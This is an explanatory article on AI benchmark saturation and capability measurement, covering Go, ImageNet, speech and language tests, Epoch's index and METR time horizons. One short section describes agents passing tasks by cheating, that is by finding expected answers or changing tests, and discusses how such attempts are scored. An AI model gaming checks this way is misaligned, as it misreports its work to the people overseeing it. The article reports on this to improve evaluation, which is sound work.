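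The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how far it searches before choosing. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

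The attacker is a poor Go player that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. A single rating describes how a program does against ordinary opponents, but an opponent that searches for the program's weaknesses can get a very different result.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs against newly trained attackers:

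| Repair | Games lost with 65,536 visits per move |
| --- | --- |
| Continued training on known attack positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The repairs helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took little compute. But KataGo's defense did not generalize, so changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it made the attack work again. People see little difference between these variations and find them about equally easy to defend against.

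### Image recognition

In ImageNet's best-known test, programs called classifiers assign each of 50,000 photographs to one of 1,000 categories. The human error rate is usually given as 5.1%, and classifiers had beaten it by early 2015. That figure comes from one person, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 pictures after practising on 500. A second person, who practised less, got about 12% wrong. Recruiting more people is hard because the categories include many similar-looking breeds and species. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible to have untrained people choose among all 1,000.

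The human figure of 5.1% also allows five guesses per picture, whereas researchers now mostly report accuracy with one guess. That accuracy reached 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). We can't tell from the human figure whether 91% is above or below human level.

The plateau is close to the level we would expect from the faulty labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had a trained team relabel all 50,000 pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Those include the labels on 1,886 pictures that show nothing from any category. The original label is also wrong on 4,150 of the other 48,114 pictures, so a program that always named an object actually in the picture could score at most 91.4% on the original labels. The best classifier in their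 comparison, EVA-02, scored 91.3%.

Wrong labels put a ceiling near 91% on the original score. EVA-02 has reached that ceiling but still makes real errors, and its score on the corrected labels is also only 91.4%. It named a correct object in about 97% of the pictures whose original label was right, but in only about a third of those whose label was wrong. The published figures imply that it repeated the wrong label on at least a third of the mislabelled pictures. It may have learned the labellers' mistakes from ImageNet's training pictures, or it may confuse the same look-alike species that they did.

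Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had seen signs of this earlier, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They collected new labels and found that gains on the old labels had become less closely tied to gains on the new ones. Some then-recent models agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did.

In 2019, Recht and colleagues checked whether years of work on the same test had produced programs that did well only on its pictures. They made a new test set by repeating the original collection procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs that did best on the old pictures generally also did best on the new ones. This suggests that the progress was real, though it depended on the pictures being of a familiar kind and difficulty. Labeling errors may also account for some of the drop, since Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new pictures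 have wrong labels.

EVA-02's accuracy fell to 58% when Volkov and colleagues cropped the photographs tightly around single objects. Toys, drawings and other imitations also caused more errors than real objects did.

### Speech

The best-known parity claim in speech comes from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), which compared Microsoft's system with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. On Switchboard, where strangers discuss an assigned topic, the professionals got 5.9% of words wrong and the system 5.8%. On CallHome, where friends and relatives talk freely, the figures were 11.3% and 11.0%.

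IBM's researchers doubted the human figures and had people transcribe the calls again. They concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that parity on Switchboard was within reach, but that no system had achieved it yet. They called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". Most of the available training recordings resembled Switchboard, so the machines were better prepared for that test than for CallHome.

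In August 2017, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, so the score had kept improving after the first parity claim. But Switchboard is a narrow test of American telephone speech. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from five companies on interviews with Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, both far above 5.1%.

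### Reading and language tests

SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia passages, while GLUE and SuperGLUE each combine several tests of language understanding. Systems passed the human baseline on the first version of SQuAD in early 2018 and on GLUE in 2019. SuperGLUE, the harder replacement for GLUE, came out in May 2019. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reported that systems based on BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored nearly 20 points below people. Less than two years later, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) listed a Microsoft model at 90.3, just above the human score of 89.8. The report noted that the scores were averages and did not mean machines were better on every task.

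Scores went on rising past the human baselines. By the time Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, reviewed the rankings, the human baseline was eighth on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on the second version of SQuAD. They argue that many of these comparisons were unfair to people:

- On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered a small sample of the questions and systems answered all of them. For one task, BoolQ, the human score of 89% comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. The margin of error for a sample that small is about six percentage points, so it could not show that the best system, at 92.4%, was better.
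- The first version of SQuAD had at least three people answer each question. It took one person's answer as the human attempt and marked it against the others', which probably underestimates what a careful reader can do.
- Some participants earned as little as $3.60 an hour. On MultiRC, a set of yes-or-no judgements about a text, the human score was only 81.8, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay may be part of the reason.
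- Some answer keys contain mistakes. In one example, a passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with it, and the key says yes.

A person who has read the passage will get the last question wrong, but a system might get it right by learning patterns in the training examples that have nothing to do with the passage. The systems may still have been good at reading, and some tests were fairer. In one SuperGLUE task, for instance, five people who had passed a qualifying round voted on each answer. They scored 93.6%, against 96% for the best system. But the human baselines are too uneven to support a general claim that machines understood language better than people did.

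### Using the old cases to judge general models

Chess and Go programs kept improving on the original measure long after parity because each stronger program gave the next one a harder opponent. A test with a fixed answer key does not get harder, so researchers have to write a new one, as they did with SuperGLUE and again with the harder exams of 2025 and 2026. Chess ratings are flattening, but engines can still play each other to find out which is better, whereas researchers have to correct ImageNet's labels before its flat scores can distinguish between models.

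An Elo rating would be useful for everything, but it requires a way to determine who won. The rules determine that in chess. For legal advice or research plans, people would have to compare the results, and the rating would be only as good as their judgement.

The games also show that human ability is not a natural stopping point, at least in tasks with exact results and unlimited practice. They are less informative about where a general model would improve after parity, because a chess engine can only get better at chess, while a general model could stay level on one test and improve at many other things.

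When ChatGPT appeared, it did worse on the old language tests than earlier systems trained specifically for them. It scored 58 on COPA, a SuperGLUE task about cause and effect, where specialised systems got about 99 and people 100. In Volkov and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a far more versatile system than any image classifier, scored 72.5% on ImageNet's old labels, well below EVA-02. But on single-object pictures with wrong labels, it named the right object 46% of the time, against 36% for EVA-02. Its score may be slightly inflated because annotators had seen suggestions from models of this kind. The top scores on these tests did not reflect most of what the general models could do.

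The Go results are harder to apply to other AI systems. Tseng and colleagues argue that if such strong programs can't be made safe from attack in a game with fixed rules, doing so in open-ended work will probably be harder still. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo also has to learn about the ring from examples, while a person can warn a human beginner about it in a few sentences. A general model can read such a warning, but it may not act on it in the middle of a long task.

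## Statistical studies across many benchmarks

General models are tested on dozens of benchmarks, and scores have flattened on some but are still rising on others. Several groups have combined these scores to find out how many benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and whether ability kept rising after scores on those benchmarks flattened.

### How many benchmarks still separate the best models

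Ott and colleagues described benchmark plateaus in 2022 but gave no numerical rule for when a benchmark counts as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues wrote such a rule and applied it to 60 text benchmarks drawn from AI developers' reports and the research literature. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and whether its questions are public.

Their saturation index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's score, s₅, on a test of n questions:

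error = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

index = e^(−((s₁ − s₅) / error)²)

The error is the gap that chance could typically produce. If the real gap is much smaller than that, the index is close to 1 and the top models are indistinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

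Akhtar and colleagues use √n where the formula normally has n, because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise almost never count as saturated. This change has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. With √n, the error is 6.2 points and the index is 0.79, which is high saturation. With n, the error is 1.1 points and the index is below 0.001, which indicates a clear difference between the models.

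Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this affects their results. Using n hardly changed the ranking of the benchmarks (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. So the ranking is more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

The index also ignores how high the scores are, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnant rather than saturated.

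Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but this trend was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The effect of size comes partly from the index's formula, since a larger test shrinks the error and lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

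They also concluded that benchmarks written by experts take longer to saturate. At similar ages, these were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which makes the comparison difficult. One of their examples of a durable benchmark is ARC-AGI, whose first version dates from 2019. That example no longer holds, since the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

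Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that secrecy may not help because developers gradually tune their models to a familiar type of question, even if they never see the questions themselves.

### Joining easy and hard tests into one scale

Ho and colleagues built a capability index that links easy tests to hard ones through models tested on both. This lets the index show whether models are still improving, which a count of saturated benchmarks can't do.

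A small invented case shows the method. It uses the curve that links ability to score, with no faulty questions and the same steepness for both tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Y | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| Z | not taken | 73% | 5 |

The scale needs a starting point, so the easy test gets a difficulty of 0. Running the curve backwards then gives the gap between ability and difficulty:

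ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score))

X's score of 73% gives a gap of 1, so its ability is 1. Y's 95% on the easy test gives it an ability of 3. Y scored 27% on the hard test, a gap of −1, so the hard test's difficulty is 4. Z's ability is one unit above that, at 5. X and Z have no test in common, but the method places them four units apart.

The result is fragile because only one model connects the tests. If Y had scored 93% on the easy test, its estimated ability would be 2.6, and the estimates for the hard test and Z would also fall by 0.4. Faulty questions can cause larger errors. If 5% of the easy test's questions were faulty, Y would already be at the ceiling, and nobody could tell from that test how far Y's ability exceeded it.

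Ho and colleagues therefore used 1,324 overlapping scores, covering about a fifth of all possible pairings of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer scores. They estimated all the abilities and difficulties at once, along with a steepness for each benchmark, by finding the values that predicted the real scores most closely. The estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are the least certain, and probably too high, because most models still score near zero on them.

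Ability on this scale rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the method uses no release dates. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the models' time horizons, a measure from outside the benchmarks, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This suggests that one number captures much of what the benchmarks have in common, even though some models have specialised strengths, such as the Claude models in programming.

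### Has the index slowed down?

Epoch publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models mean anything, and there is no highest possible value. These models set records:

| Date | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | 121–130 |
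| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 | 133–138 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | set by definition |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 153–157 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 | 159–165 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 159–166 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | not given |

The last value comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it within days.

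The record score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch gives a rate of 6 points a year for models that don't do this. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, at 14 points a year the time horizon doubles about every four months.

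Ho and colleagues had already found that progress sped up in April 2024, when the yearly gain on their scale went from 0.35 to 0.69 units. On its own, this is weak evidence, because their method also detected a speedup 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. But time horizons, a different measure, also began growing faster that year, by 40% according to Epoch AI.

Between late April and the start of September 2026, the record on the index rose by less than one point, although the leading companies released several new models. In August, a slowdown was a reasonable suspicion. By mid-November the record was more than 11 points higher. If it had risen at 14 points a year, it would have reached only about 168 by then.

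Some of that jump may come from the calculation. Epoch re-estimates every model whenever it adds new results, so old values can shift slightly. It has also changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. Even so, a few flat months are too few to show that progress has stalled.

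### Where people fall on the scale

The index doesn't show when models reached human level, because Ho and colleagues only placed AI systems on it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people by treating each group of humans as if it were another model, using human scores from published studies:

| Group | Estimated ability | When the best models passed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
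| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet |
| Top performer | 4.53 | not yet |

The last column describes the models in the Lab's data. GPT-5 was the strongest of these, at 2.81. The Lab expected models to reach the level of the top performers around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

The Lab placed domain experts at the same level as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has an ECI of about 145. The record ECI rose from that score to 174 between March 2025 and November 2026, or about 18 points a year. This is faster than the trend of 14 points a year, so progress on these benchmarks did not slow after models passed the experts.

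The experts' position is uncertain, though, because most groups have only two to four scores. One score for skilled generalists comes from a single computer science PhD student, who got 40% on a set of competition mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, one group of experts scored 81% and another 70%. If the test had a steepness of 1, that difference alone would shift the experts' position by 0.6 units, roughly a year of AI progress at recent rates.

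The neat order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks the Lab included. It removed eight of the 38, mainly tests of common sense and visual understanding, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. This happened because the average people had mostly taken the tests that are hard for AI, so the method gave them a high ability score, while the experts had taken difficult science exams and got more questions wrong.

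The scale works for comparing models with experts on technical questions, but human ability in general can't be placed at a single point on it. A reader of the Lab's post objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so models can't have overtaken them in any broad sense. The Lab replied that its claim covers only closed technical questions, on which experts with limited time scored worse than the models.

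### What the index leaves out

Epoch can only include tasks that someone has turned into a benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks cover only a small part of economically useful work. The ECI also requires scores between 0 and 1, so it excludes tests that rank models by Elo ratings. Such ratings often come from people picking the better of two answers, so judgement tasks are especially likely to be missing.

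The index could mislead by flattening while models are still improving at work it doesn't cover, or by continuing to rise only because developers concentrated on the skills that benchmarks reward. Epoch sees some evidence that developers have focused on benchmarks this way, particularly with open-weight models (those that anyone can download).

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which can show whether a model's gains are concentrated in one of these fields. They don't measure gains in work that has no benchmark.

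### Individual benchmarks and false ceilings

A single benchmark's score history is easier to understand than an index, but it depends on test conditions that change over time. On GPQA Diamond, one of the simpler cases, the best models score about 95%, well above both groups of experts. Skilled people from other fields got only 22%, which is worse than chance, probably because the test's makers favoured questions that such people tended to miss.

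Researchers introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, after earlier exams became too easy. In the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scores 74.2% with tools, up from 65.6% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scores only 57.2%. But Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI in October, and Anthropic's table also puts it nine points ahead of Fable 5.1 on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test. Humanity's Last Exam alone would therefore rank Astra and Fable 5.1 in the wrong order.

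Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 by more on some practical tests than on this exam. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, its score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. The developer reported these figures itself, and a score in the middle of the range is easier to raise than one near the top, so the comparison is only weak evidence of where the model improved most.

Epoch changed the questions in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of its mathematics benchmark, after launch. When the benchmark launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% (42 of 43) for the company's new model.

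Removing seven problems explains very little of that 93-point rise over 14 months. Two or three correct answers are about 5% of 50 problems and 5% to 7% of 43. Corrected answer keys may have added some points, since a model could have lost marks for right answers on the old set, but they can't plausibly account for most of the gain.

Faulty tests had a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model a reported bug in a real program and runs automatic tests on its fix. Some of these tests reject working code, either because they accept only one way of writing the fix or because they check for behavior that isn't in the task description.

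OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in February 2026, choosing ones that models often failed. The news site The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%.

A programmer who did everything the tasks required would score near that level. A model could score higher by guessing what the tests check for or by reproducing the original fix from memory, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

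In October, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Epoch had begun to check other benchmarks more systematically. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch had graded one more benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to grade another four. Epoch didn't pick these benchmarks at random, so its results don't measure how common serious faults are, but faults like those in SWE-bench Verified are evidently not rare.

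### What correct answers still reveal

Two models can answer every question on a test correctly and still differ in how they do it. One may find a bug immediately, while the other tries several wrong fixes first. The transcripts, which record everything the models wrote and did, show these differences. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether such differences can predict how well models do on harder questions.

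*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) recreated saturation with past results. For each half-year, the researchers used the models from the previous half-year as a reference group. A question counted as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. The researchers then tried to predict the ability of 16 newer models using only transcripts in which those models had answered saturated questions correctly. They checked the predictions against the newer models' results on the remaining, harder questions.

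The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two transcripts and decides which one shows more ability. Comparisons with the reference models, whose ability was known, then gave an estimate for each new model. The baseline gave every new model the average ability of the reference group, since scores on saturated questions offered nothing better. These are the average squared errors:

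| Domain | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The overall squared error was 5.3 times lower with pairwise judging. Squaring makes the improvement look larger than it is, since the typical prediction was off by about 0.5 units instead of 1.2. The baseline is also easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than those of the previous half-year. A baseline that added the usual half-year of progress would be harder to beat.

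Only the results for programming and cybersecurity were statistically significant on their own. Both involve agentic tasks, where a transcript shows the model's actions as well as its reasoning. In cybersecurity, removing tool use from the transcripts raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79. In programming, removing tool use made no difference, but removing the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62.

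That is a practical problem because companies usually hide the reasoning of their leading models. The researchers tested the method without that reasoning on six such models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still beat the baseline on programming for all six. So models that look equal on an easy test can differ in ability, and the way they solve the test can reveal some of that difference.

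The method failed on the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three new models of the older type and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, which the judges placed two to three units too low. Deleting the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explained only part of it. The judges had learned to recognize ability by signs in the older models that did not carry over to the new ones.

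## Experiments with AI agents on long and interactive tasks

A transcript can show which of two models found a bug faster, but a more direct test is to give both a longer job and see which one finishes it. In these experiments, the model works alone in a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Researchers call a model working this way an agent.

The best-known experiments come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. Philanthropies provide most of its funding, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no money.

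### From human working time to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time that skilled people need, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for ten hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out how METR calculated the horizons on its well-known chart. The tasks were mostly software jobs, such as writing a function or training a small classifier, and the procedure had four steps:

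1. Software engineers attempted each task while METR timed them, typically about four attempts per task. METR combined the times of the successful attempts using the geometric mean, which for times of one hour and four hours is two hours.
2. An agent attempted the same task several times, with the same instructions. A program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fitted a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
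4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's horizon. METR also read off the time at 80%.

The curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The parameter a depends on the agent's ability, and b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The same curve links ability to benchmark scores, with difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time.

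Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and b is 0.6, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the agent's 80% horizon is about five times shorter, or two hours. On the same curve, the agent has a 65% chance of completing a five-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a 20-hour one. Its 99% horizon would be about three minutes, though the curve is probably unreliable that far from the middle.

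The gap can be wider than this in practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Users who needed an agent to succeed four times out of five would have seen little improvement.

Some of that gap may be noise, because METR estimated b separately for each model. In a research note, METR tried using one value of b for all models, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this predicts unseen results better on 11 of their 12 measures. With a shared b, the 50% and 80% horizons always rise by the same factor.

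### Errors in the human times

The horizon can be no more accurate than the human times used to calculate it. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian examined, for example because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own circle.

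*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as two people's times typically differ, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Including failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.

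The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies all the horizons by that factor, which leaves their growth rate unchanged. So the rate of progress is better established than whether a particular model can do, say, a 12-hour task.

An error that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

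The chart's logarithmic scale is also misleading because it makes going from 3 to 30 minutes look like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily at most other lengths. An agent that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones.

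In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) extends the objection to all measures of AI capability. He argues that none has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Without equal units, it is hard to say whether capability itself is growing exponentially, even if the horizons are.

### How the first tasks ran out

The horizons have grown from seconds to many hours. Most of these values come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*:

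| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years, doubling about every four and a half months. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult. The later growth falls outside that range, so their finding can't explain why horizons kept rising after 2024.

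METR knew that it would need harder tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks used for its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. The revised suite of January 2026 increased the total from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026, update on Time Horizon 1.1).

Within weeks, METR's suite had too few hard tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That estimate requires tasks the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and Opus 4.6 completed over 80% of the suite. As Lee points out, nobody could then tell whether progress had really accelerated in those months or the estimate had come out high by chance.

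METR gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Stronger models could therefore have appeared in the following months without any visible rise on the chart.

One way around the limit is to estimate a horizon from a model's capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes such an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which puts the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the link between the index and the horizon stays the same for models stronger than any METR could measure.

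### What counts as a success

Horizons also depend on how METR treats cheating. An agent can sometimes get a program to mark a task as complete without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer or changing the tests. Suppose the agent with the ten-hour horizon passes half of its attempts at ten-hour tasks, but one in ten of all its attempts passed by cheating. If those attempts count as failures, its success rate is 40%. If cheating has a similar effect on tasks of other lengths, the horizon falls from ten hours to about 6.3. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives a success rate of 44% and a horizon of about 7.7 hours.

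None of these rules is obviously correct. Counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure can underestimate the agent's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice of rule also changes the estimated growth rate.

### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

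On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite of tasks, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Progress had stayed exponential on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, but models were weaker at work that depends on judgement.

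This suggests that the old suite had too few hard tasks to measure the agents' continued improvement. A chart based only on those tasks would have shown a plateau in 2026 caused entirely by the limits of the test.

The new figures probably depend even more on how METR determines human completion times. METR estimated the lengths of the added tasks, and very long tasks are expensive to time directly. If it overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks by a factor of two but got the shorter ones right, the latest horizons could be up to one doubling too high, or about four months of progress at the pace of the original chart.

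### Tidy tasks and real work

Even an accurate horizon describes only tasks like those in the suite. In its original study, METR listed several ways these tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin bases much of his criticism on them. A program has to be able to score every task, which rules out many that need sensible value judgements. The agent never has to work with other agents or compete against them. It rarely has to use a limited resource carefully, and few tasks penalise mistakes.

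METR also rated the original tasks by how many messy features of real work they had. On the messier half, no model in the study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. But the models date from early 2025 or before, when the longest horizon was about an hour, so the 30% figure is out of date. A gap between tidy and messy tasks may well remain. Records from inside AI companies suggest it does, since Naam says the real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time take minutes rather than hours. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on tasks of two to four hours doubled to 46% between March and October.

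Another METR experiment compares agents with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents are more cost-effective than people below that budget and less cost-effective above it.

METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

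The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's rate, people would achieve a gain of about 4% for $10,000. The best agents were worth using for the first small improvement, but they made no further gains with the rest of the budget, whereas people would have.

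The human rate is very uncertain, as METR stresses, and newer models may do better. The contest is also unusually hard, because the agents started from a program that people had been improving for nearly two years. The experiment still captures persistence and skill at choosing what to try next, which a pass mark would miss. These were a large part of the job, because people had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but that many weren't very original. He called one of GPT-5.5's optimisations clever.

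### Games without instructions

Agents have improved much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

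On the same day, the foundation reported a score of 99.9% for Astra using a different harness. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it has available at any moment. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long game can exceed that limit, so something has to determine which earlier moves and discoveries the model can still see.

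The two September scores therefore don't show progress over time. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models, and it is still much higher than the scores from March and July. The 99.9% score is more relevant for judging what a company's complete system can do. The 37-point difference also suggests that most of Astra's failures on the standard harness came from losing track of what it had already learned, since it solved nearly all the games when it had better access to that information.

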